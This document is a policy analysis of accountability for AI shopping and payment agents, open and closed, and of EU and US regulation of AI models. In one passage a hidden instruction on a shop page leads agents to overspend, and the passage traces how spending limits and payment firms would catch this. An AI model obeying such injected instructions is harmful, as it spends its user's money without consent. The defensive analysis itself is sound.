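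Closed agents need protection against altered records as much as open agents do. Meta shows Muse's users an audit trail, but Meta also maintains that trail and would have a motive to alter it if Muse made an expensive mistake.

Fingerprints can't reveal an action that the agent never logged, but the shop's copy of the signed order and the payment firm's record of the payment can. For this to work, the signature has to cover what the agent ordered. Meunier and Major require only that it cover the shop's domain name or the full address of the page. A signature over the domain name alone stays valid for any request to that shop until it expires, so a dishonest shop could attach it to an order for ten parts when the agent had ordered one. An agent can include a fingerprint of the order in what it signs, and a standard for purchases should require this.

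Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked NIST for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A delegation token would record what the user permitted, for example one purchase of up to 100 euros, and a signed order would record what the agent bought. The logs also need protection, since NIST finds that passwords and access keys often end up in logs unencrypted.

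### Withdrawing permission

An issuer can cancel an agent's credential when a user reports a problem, just as a bank cancels a lost card. Each credential has a unique number, and the issuer publishes a list of the numbers it has cancelled. A shop checks the list before it accepts an agent's order. Alternatively, the issuer can make each credential valid for only a few minutes and decline to renew it. The shop then doesn't need to check a list, but the agent has to contact the issuer every few minutes.

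Signed web requests don't yet have a way to cancel a stolen key immediately. If a thief steals an agent's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its web address, but shops will accept requests signed with the stolen key until their stored copies of the public key expire. In Meunier and Major's example, a shop may keep its copy for a day, during which the thief could place 1,440 orders at a rate of one a minute.

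The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the many companies that asked for unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Several of them would profit from such a system. Okta sells identity management, for example, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents that relies on them.

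Cancelling a credential blocks an agent from services that require it but doesn't stop the program. A self-hosted agent with no valid credentials can still read public websites or search for flaws in software on the user's own machine.

### Reporting incidents

A shop could use a reporting channel if it received 50 orders in one morning for a part that none of the buyers wanted.

1. Each agent's operator publishes a contact address alongside the agent's public key.
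2. The shop sends the order, its signature and a description of the problem to that address.
3. The operator compares the order with the agent's log to find out whether the cause was the user's instructions, the harness, a plug-in or the model.
4. The operator tells the shop and whoever maintains the faulty part, and adds the case to a shared database where other shops can look for the same pattern.

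Some of this already exists. Security researchers report flaws in OpenClaw's code to public databases, but those databases are not meant for cases where an agent buys the wrong part even though its code has no flaw. A companion draft at the IETF describes a card on which an agent's operator would state its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys, and the contact address could go there too. The shared database is the least developed piece. Meunier and Major deliberately leave out any way for one website to share its opinion of an agent with another website.

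They have good reason to be cautious, since a company could file false reports against a competitor's agent. Signatures would help here too. If a signature covers the contents of the order, the shop can prove that the agent sent it, and the database could give less weight to reports without that proof.

### What existing standards cover

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project that would test existing identity standards on agents. The project would cover identification, permissions, delegation, logging, and tracing where an agent's instructions and data came from. It would take place at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds sample systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

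The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference session on the project. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), summarises the responses and still invites comments.

The project's first stage covers only agents inside businesses and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a self-hosted agent that visits a public shop. NIST acknowledged in its August post that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a shop can't control how they identify themselves and may mistake them for people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking for ways to give agents credentials tied to their users.

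Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, approached the subject from the other end and examined what connection standards already contain. In June they read the specifications of five protocols and scored them on six criteria:

- Membership: rules for admitting agents to a group, removing them and giving them roles
- Deliberation: a structured way for agents to make and challenge arguments
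- Voting: a way to combine the agents' preferences into a decision
- Dissent: a guarantee that minority views stay in the record
- Human escalation: conditions under which a decision goes to a person
- Audit: a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision

A protocol received two points for each criterion its specification fully supported, one for each it partially supported and none where the function was absent, so the maximum was 12.

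| Protocol | Main purpose | Partial support for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Handing over tasks | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Negotiation between agents | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages across a network | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

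No protocol fully supported any of the criteria, and none supported voting, dissent or human escalation even partially. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that the protocols help agents coordinate but lack a layer for governing them as a community.

Half the available points are for deliberation, voting and dissent, which measure how well a group of agents can reach a decision together, so these low scores are not safety ratings. Those criteria matter in Kang and Diponegoro's own example, in which five agents at a company jointly decide whether a system meets its compliance requirements, but not for a single agent buying a spare part. ANP scored zero although it gives agents cryptographic identities, which would help a shop considerably. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task, but it earned nothing for human escalation because the request doesn't pass a group's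 decision to a human authority. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that a partial score involves judgement, and that developers can build governance on top of a protocol that doesn't define it.

The five duties are a better test for ordinary purchases. Applied to the two most important standards, they give a different picture.

| Duty | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent and its principal | Partial: OAuth can identify the account and the program that connects | Partial: an Agent Card describes the agent but doesn't prove whom it acts for |
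| Limit what it may do | Partial: OAuth can restrict access | Partial: agents can agree to use OAuth |
| Keep a reliable record | Partial: tool calls return structured results, but without a tamper-evident log | Absent: an optional extension links related messages but doesn't protect the record |
| Allow revocation | Partial: through OAuth | Partial: through OAuth, if the agents use it |
| Report incidents | Absent | Absent |

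On the same scale of zero to two points per duty, MCP would score 4 out of 10 and A2A would score 3. Most of those points come from OAuth, which developers can leave out of either protocol. Xiong and colleagues add that MCP servers handle permissions inconsistently, so companies still depend on their own isolation and approval steps. They also say that nobody has settled how to validate Agent Cards on a large scale.

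A2A could fill the gaps without a new protocol because it allows extensions that add data and requirements. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet used one for governance. A group of shops and agent developers could write the five duties as an extension. It would be voluntary, though, and developers would have little reason to adopt it until enough shops demanded it.

### OpenClaw Enterprise

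In September 2026, the open project OpenClaw announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a version for companies that is meant to supply some of these functions. It adds a control plane, the central software from which an organisation manages all its agents, and lets several teams share the system while keeping their agents separate. Lin describes hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, sandboxes, detailed permissions, reviews by a language model, and auditing throughout an agent's life. Red Hat and Nvidia are helping to develop the software, which is free and runs on an organisation's own infrastructure.

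The platform is most useful for setting limits and keeping records inside one organisation. An administrator controls the permission rules, so an employee can't simply delete one. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer who describes an internal agent that can trace a fault in an app, write a fix and merge it into the code, so such rules will matter a good deal. But the organisation as a whole can change any part of the platform, including the log. Lin describes no way for an outside shop to verify an agent's identity and permissions, or for outsiders to report a problem.

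At the announcement, the developers considered the software ready only for internal pilot projects and planned version 1.0 for later in the year. They had not yet published a reference architecture, the document that would show how the protections work together. Companies could read the code, but they would have to work out for themselves whether a particular combination of harness, sandbox and permissions was safe.

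### Two agents buy the same part

Suppose Ana and Ben each need an 80-euro dishwasher pump. Ana uses a closed agent that runs on its provider's servers. Ben runs OpenClaw and an open-weight model on his home computer. Each signs a delegation token that permits one order of up to 100 euros before midnight, and each pays with a virtual card that has the same limit, set by the payment firm.

| Duty | Who can enforce it for Ana's agent | Who can enforce it for Ben's agent | If Ben alters the agent |
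|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Provider and shop | Shop | Works only if the shop demands a credential from every buyer |
| Limit | Provider, shop and payment firm | Shop and payment firm | The outside limits still work |
| Record | Provider, shop and payment firm | Shop and payment firm, for their own part | Their records remain reliable, but Ben's may not |
| Revoke | Provider, identity provider, shop and payment firm | Identity provider, shop and payment firm | They can refuse the agent but not stop it |
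| Report | Provider, shop and payment firm | Shop and payment firm | They can still report what they see |

Identification is the easiest duty for Ben to evade. If the agent stops signing its requests, a shop can refuse to serve it only if the shop can tell that it is an agent, and Ben could have the agent click through the shop in an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major emphasise that an unsigned request is no evidence that the sender is a machine, a person or someone with something to hide. To stop unsigned agents from passing as people, the shop would have to ask all customers to prove their identity at checkout, including people who have never used an agent.

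Spending limits hold up much better. Suppose a hidden instruction on the shop's page tells both agents to order ten pumps for 800 euros. Ana's provider may catch this, and so may Ben's harness, unless he has removed the check. Even if both fail, the shop can see that the order exceeds the limit in the token, and the payment firm will decline the charge. If the instruction instead tells the agents to order one pump from each of ten shops, each shop sees a valid token and an 80-euro order. Only someone who sees all the orders can tell that they total 800 euros. For Ben's agent, that is the payment firm, which can stop the second order without knowing anything about the model or the harness.

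Ben can always sign a new token for 1,000 euros and ask for a higher limit on the card. This is acceptable because the limit was there to protect Ben's money, but the shop has to enforce any rule that protects other people, such as a maximum number of orders an hour.

If Ben denies ordering the pump, the shop can produce the signed token and the signed order. These show that someone with Ben's keys permitted the purchase, whatever Ben's own log contains, but they don't show why the agent chose that pump. If Ana's agent had made the choice, her provider could find the reason in its records. The explanation for Ben's agent's choice exists only on Ben's computer, where he can delete it. Outside records are therefore enough to establish who bought what, but often not what went wrong.

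Ana's provider can halt her agent within seconds, but only Ben can halt his, though the shop and the payment firm can stop it from buying anything. If Ben rented the model, its host could also cut off the agent and might have a record of the text that passed through the model, but a standard can't depend on this because Ben could switch hosts.

The largest difference is in reporting. If Ana's agent misreads product pages, its provider may notice the same mistake among thousands of customers and correct it for all of them. Each OpenClaw user sees only one agent. The OpenClaw Foundation could invite reports, but it would hear mainly from conscientious users. Shops and payment firms could detect a pattern among agents that identify their harness, which gives the foundation a reason to encourage honest identification.

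For purchases like these, the two agents can meet a comparable standard because neither can buy anything unless a shop and a payment firm agree. The same approach gives little protection when Ben's agent does something that needs nobody's consent, such as writing malicious software.

### What the duties would cost

If Google vouches for an agent at every shop, Google can learn where its user shops, a drawback that South and colleagues acknowledge in their design. One remedy is to give the user a different pseudonym at each shop. Another is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that users keep themselves and that lets them reveal only what is necessary. Ben could then prove that a bank had approved a purchase of up to 100 euros without revealing an email address or date of birth. But developers have less experience with such credentials than with OpenID Connect, and making them easy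 to renew and cancel would take extra work.

Signed requests also reduce Ben's privacy more than Ana's. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or a role, not an individual, because websites could use an individual's key to track that person. Ana's provider can use one key for millions of customers, so the key alone doesn't identify Ana. Ben's agent has only one user, so websites could use its key to track him from site to site. OpenClaw users could avoid this by sharing a signing service, but they would depend on whoever ran it and could all lose access if one of them misbehaved.

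Some people have good reasons not to identify their agents. A journalist might use one to check whether a shop charges customers different prices, and a shop that knew who had sent the agent could show it a special price. Meunier and Major recommend against using their protocol for agents meant to remain anonymous, and they stress that the protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests worse, though websites may do so anyway. A fair standard would require credentials for purchases and account changes, but not for reading public pages.

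Volunteer projects could write the necessary code once and give it to all their users, but the continuing work is harder for them. Someone has to replace keys, answer incident reports and help users who have lost access, and a project without paid staff may not manage this every day. A standard could let such a project pass these jobs to a foundation or a hosting company, as long as users could choose which one.

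The most serious drawback is dependence on whoever issues the credentials. South and colleagues name Google and Facebook as typical identity providers, but Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, also sell agents. If shops trusted only a few such companies, an OpenClaw user would need a competitor's approval to buy a pump. An outage at one company could also lock out all its agents, so Meunier and Major tell websites to keep using the keys they have stored when an operator's address stops responding.

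Shops could reduce this dependence by accepting any issuer that met published conditions. Banks would be good candidates because few of them sell agents of their own, and a bank already knows who its customer is and will see the payment anyway. It could therefore vouch for Ben's agent without learning much new.

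## Whether one law can bind both kinds

Banks and shops can adopt such checks voluntarily, but only a law can make them binding on everyone. Most AI laws so far regulate model developers and hardly mention agents. They distinguish mainly between closed and open-weight models, regardless of the harness people run them in.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a harness with a model inside it, and another for general-purpose models.

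Most of the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems don't apply to free and open-source software like OpenClaw. The exemption ends if someone supplies the system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, or for a purpose that the Act prohibits. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Open-source systems must also follow the Act's transparency rules, which since 2 August 2026 have required developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. This helps a person who gets a message from an agent, but not a shop whose website the agent visits.

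The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or inform other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or caps the number of users doesn't qualify.

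The exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, a limit repeated in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early version of the EU's guide to compliance. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

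operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learned from. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and learned from about 15.5 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Newer models have probably needed more, and the Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. Until it does, an efficient developer can publish a capable model and owe very little.

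Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model, but it cannot have the developer withdraw copies already downloaded. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that retrains someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Kimi K2, that threshold would be about 10²⁴ operations. A small firm that retrained the model on 100 million tokens would use about 2 × 10¹⁹, roughly 50,000 times less. The rule sensibly spares small firms from paperwork they could not manage. But because it is based on computing power rather than danger, a firm could remove a model's safety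 training, which takes little computing power, without taking on the developer's duties.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by these large developers.

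New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar thresholds. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state exempts open-weight models or makes them hard to publish. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that Scott Wiener, the Californian senator behind SB 53, calls it a transparency law, in contrast to his earlier SB 1047, a liability law that the governor vetoed. Open and closed developers can both write a report before release, but incidents are harder for open developers to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an incident under the state laws generally has to involve actual harm. The developer of a downloaded model may learn of such harm from the news, whereas OpenAI may find it in its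 own records.

Some duties formally apply to both kinds, but only closed providers can carry them out. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* discusses a draft of a Californian bill that would require anyone who licenses a generative AI system to others to keep the right to withdraw the licence. A developer who learns that an identifiable user has altered the system so that it no longer complies must end that user's licence within 72 hours. Open-source licences normally grant permanent permission, and a coalition led by GitHub objected publicly. The blogger finds the clause less alarming than its critics do, but expects platforms that host models to react crudely, for instance by blocking Californians or refusing uploads without a signed assurance.

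### The voluntary federal review

The federal government has gone furthest in separating the two kinds. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary system to give officials access to certain advanced models before release, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The White House showed the resulting framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

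According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Open models are exempt, and the framework states that it does not restrict them after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American companies' open-weight models, while other reports describe it as covering open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for a White House review.

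The administration has not published its reasons. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, describe the competing aims of preventing serious security risks and avoiding rules so heavy that the US falls behind China. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. This would fit the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which made encouraging open models federal policy. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has linked open models with sovereignty, privacy and customisation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

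In July, when the administration was considering limits on open models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) points out that the exemption leaves the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, outside the framework. Some companies that publish weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

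The complaint about Chinese models is weaker than it looks, because a voluntary review could not cover them anyway, and CAISI, the government's testing centre, already examines them after release. The exemption matters more for American open models, because it lets their developers skip review at the one stage when they can still correct every copy. For now this does little harm, since even the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trails the leading closed models. But the exemption applies however capable a model is, so an American company could avoid review of its strongest model by publishing the weights.

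The review seems to have become less voluntary since August. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

| Rule | Trigger | Party bound | Main duty | Penalty |
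|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | General-purpose model on the EU market | Developer | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with less for open-source models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Developer, open or closed | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | The same |
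| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety documents, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Large developer | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Closed model with leading abilities and security risks | Developer that agrees to take part | Allow a 30-day government review | None |

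### Three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would replace this voluntary system with binding rules. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require someone outside the developer to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override those laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes.

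| Bill | Who needs approval | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Nobody routinely, though the government could block a dangerous model | Licensed independent organisations |
| MONITOR | Developers of advanced models, before every release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI | Developers, whose models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers open weights in the most detail. It defines "deploy" to include letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Releasing the weights of a model already on sale is a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would have to publish information about such a change before or when they make it, according to the Office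 of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

Two details in the bill suggest that its drafters expected open releases to continue. Developers have to protect only their "nonpublic" weights from theft, and the standard for acceptable safety weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks. But a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that another model already gives the same help, because information counts as publicly available only if people can find it in a similar form somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model.

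The heavier duties depend on the developer's size. A developer would need a safety framework and a yearly audit only if, over three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Assessments by the licensed organisations would apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A small firm that retrained an open-weight model would be exempt from both sets of duties. The retrained model could still count as a frontier model, because the bill adds the computing power used for retraining to the original total. It is less clear whether the firm would then count as a frontier developer, with the lighter duty to publish. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the July version. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive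 of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have a more direct effect, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Since nobody can recall published weights, the regulator would probably want much stronger evidence before approving an open release than a closed one. A licensing law also has to settle how to treat modified copies. Requiring a licence for every retrained version of an approved model would bring the regulator thousands of applications from people without lawyers, but exempting all retrained versions would let someone remove an approved model's safeguards and republish it.

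The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Three members of the House outlined it in November and have since circulated it as a discussion draft. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as limited to serious and immediate danger and adds that violations would carry civil penalties.

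The bill would not end open releases of most models, because it concerns frontier AI and an open-weight model a year behind the frontier should be able to meet any reasonable standard. But the best open-weight models are close enough to the frontier to need testing, and their evaluators would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. A model that passed only because of its filters could be sold as a closed product but not released with open weights.

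The bill's liability rule could discourage open releases more than its tests would. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose one user in a million causes $10 million of such harm. A closed provider can cover the cost by charging every user an extra $10. A developer that gives its model away has nobody to charge, and cannot reduce the risk by watching how people use the model. A cautious company will stop publishing its strongest models if the final bill holds developers liable for copies that others have modified, but can keep publishing them if liability passes to whoever made the change. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, says they are still seeking comments on the text.

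A draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean Ball makes whoever retrains a model the developer of the new version. This protects the original developer, but it may leave a victim with a claim against a firm that has no money.

The other approach appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. Developers of a frontier model would be liable for any catastrophe it caused, even if they had been careful and the model had no provable defect. The institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) explains that all frontier developers in the chain would be jointly liable and that publishing weights would not release a developer from responsibility. If a model caused $2 billion of damage, and 70% of the fault lay with a Chinese developer and 30% with an American one, the victims could collect the whole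 sum from the American company, which would then have to recover the Chinese developer's $1.4 billion share in China. Victims would be more likely to be paid, but American companies would hesitate to build on Chinese models.

### A trade of antitrust protection for open weights

The leading AI labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them work together against security threats, including model theft and distillation by Chinese competitors, without facing antitrust liability. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, suggested that labs using the safe harbour should be required in return to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

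The proposal addresses the complaint that American companies release open models when it suits them, so a developer choosing one to build on can't tell whether it will have a successor. Qwen and DeepSeek are safer choices in that respect. Regular American releases would also let hosts compete on price across more models.

A lab's willingness to accept would depend largely on how long it could wait before publishing a model's weights. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six. A leading lab that published each model a year after launch would lose few sales, but the public would gain little, because better open models would already be available. If the lab had to publish after two months, its model would beat every existing open one, and many of its customers would stop paying. A delay of four or five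 months would produce better American open models than any available now, though Kimi would still be ahead. Both sides might agree to a delay in that range.

The labs' other concern is distillation, which the safe harbour is supposed to help them prevent. A lab that published a model's weights could not stop rivals from distilling it by closing their accounts, but publishing only older or smaller versions would limit what rivals could learn.

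Some labs would also have to give up more than others. OpenAI and Google already publish some open models and signed the July letter, so they would mainly have to give up control over timing. Anthropic has never released open weights, according to Masnick, and would have to change its whole approach. It could instead refuse the deal and still benefit if the other labs' cooperation made distillation harder for everyone. If several labs reasoned this way, the safe harbour would have too few members to be much use.

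The government would gain a supply of American models that have passed a safety test. In exchange, it would give up some power to prosecute the few companies that dominate the market. Lambert and Xu, who already see Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, might think this concedes too much. Congress could limit the risk by protecting only the exchange of security information, so that an agreement on prices or release dates would remain illegal.

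The evaluation could also undermine the deal, because a lab that didn't want to publish would have little reason to make its model pass. It could keep the antitrust protection even if every model due for release failed. The protection would therefore have to lapse after a missed release, or the lab would have to publish an older model that did pass. The deal could then work for labs that already publish some weights. It would not change what Chinese developers release, because they have no use for an American antitrust exemption.

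### A payment to the wrong account

Most of these rules are about catastrophes or frontier models. An ordinary loss is a better test of whether the law can handle agents that no company runs.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model. Three programmers at a small firm in Lisbon retrain it for bookkeeping and offer the result for free on a model-sharing site. Clara, a self-employed decorator in Vienna, runs it in OpenClaw on a server she rents from a German company. The agent misreads an invoice and pays €6,000 to a stranger, who disappears with the money.

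| Party | Rules that apply | Can Clara recover the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | AI Act duties for models | No, since any fine goes to the public purse |
| Model-sharing site | EU rules on illegal content | No, since a model that makes mistakes isn't illegal |
| Lisbon firm | National contract and negligence law | Unlikely, because it sold her nothing |
| German host | Its contract with Clara | Not if the server worked |
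| Clara's bank | EU payment law | Only if the bank made a mistake or she didn't authorise the payment |
| Clara | Her own contracts and duties to others | She bears the loss |

The AI Act applies to the Chinese developer because it covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. But developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't need to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission may have no one in Europe to contact. Even if the Commission fined the developer, Clara would get nothing from it, since the Act does not create a right to compensation.

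Product liability law doesn't help either. The EU's revised directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often sue the importer instead, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. Its exemption for non-commercial open-source software may also cover the Lisbon firm's upload. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

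Clara could still sue the Lisbon firm for negligence under national law. She would have to show that the mistake came from the retraining and not from the original model, the harness or her own settings. In some countries, including Austria and Germany, courts also seldom award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant. If she had paid the firm for the model, she would have a much better claim. The three programmers might not have €6,000 to spare, but they could buy insurance.

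Clara's best protection comes from banking law rather than AI law. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. If her bank failed to do this, it may have to refund her. If it sent a warning and the agent made the transfer anyway, she will probably lose the money. A bank must also refund most payments that the customer never authorised, but Clara gave the agent access to her account, and courts haven't yet settled how far that permission extends.

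None of the American rules would help Clara even if she lived in California. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the FRONTIER bill has similar thresholds. SAFE's liability rule protects third parties, but Clara was using the agent herself.

With a closed agent such as a dot, she would at least know whom to ask. She would have a contract with OpenAI, which has a European subsidiary and could check its records to find out what went wrong. She would therefore have a defendant who can pay, though OpenAI's terms might limit what it owed her.

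If the money belonged to one of Clara's clients, however, the client could claim it from her, since using a faulty tool is not usually a defence to a debt. If the agent harmed a stranger and nobody could find out who was running it, the stranger would have no one to sue. Liability in such cases depends on the identification and record-keeping duties in the previous section.

### Duties by role or a single duty on developers

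A lawmaker could respond to cases like Clara's by making the original developer liable for all harm involving its model. The argument for this is strong where the harm is extreme, because the developer knows the model best, decides whether to publish it, and is one of the few parties that could pay for a disaster. Regulators would have only a few companies to watch, and victims would not have to work out whether the original model or someone's retraining was to blame.

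The argument is much weaker for everyday losses. Moonshot does not know that Clara exists and cannot stop her from giving an agent unlimited access to her bank account. Making Moonshot pay for her mistake would encourage it to exclude Europe from its licence or stop publishing weights, and would give Clara less reason to set a spending limit. A single duty on developers therefore applies equally to open and closed agents but makes only open ones impractical to offer.

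Assigning duties by role, which the Singapore group also favoured, avoids this problem. Besides the developer's tests and the user's care over permissions, a law could require a firm that retrains a model to check what has changed, a company that sells an agent to take responsibility for the whole product, and a host to cut off customers once it learns of serious abuse. Meta would have nearly all of these duties for Muse, while those for a self-hosted agent would be split among several people.

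But when responsibility is divided this way, each party can blame another, and the one clearly at fault may have no money. Joint liability would help among businesses, since a victim could collect from any company in the chain that had made money from the agent. Extending it to volunteers would be a mistake, because people who publish a free harness have no income from it to pay claims, and many would stop publishing if a stranger's loss could cost them their savings. Compulsory insurance, like that required of drivers, is a better answer for commercial agents that handle money.

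Foreign developers are a problem for either approach, but assigning duties by role partly solves it because somebody usually brings the model into the country. EU product law already lets people sue the importer when they can't reach the manufacturer. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines on AI models, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model. Lawmakers could extend this to any business that sells access to a foreign open-weight model or a product built on it. A host that offers Kimi as a service would have to obtain test results or commission its own tests.

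This would make Chinese models more expensive to offer, and large cloud companies could bear the cost more easily than small hosts. Publishing the test results would let small hosts rely on tests that others had paid for. Regulators would also have to distinguish between a company that sells access to Kimi and one that rents out an empty server. The seller chose the model and can be expected to know about it, but Clara's German host has no reason to look at what she installs.

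When a private person downloads a model directly from China and runs it at home, there is no importer. Nor does the AI Act count someone who uses an agent purely for private purposes as a deployer, its term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system. Ordinary law still applies, so Clara would have to pay for goods her agent ordered and could go to prison if she used it to break into a company's network. But she can be held liable only after the harm is done, and only if the police or the victim can find her. A duty to test models before publication could prevent some of the worst cases if the developer's government enforces it.
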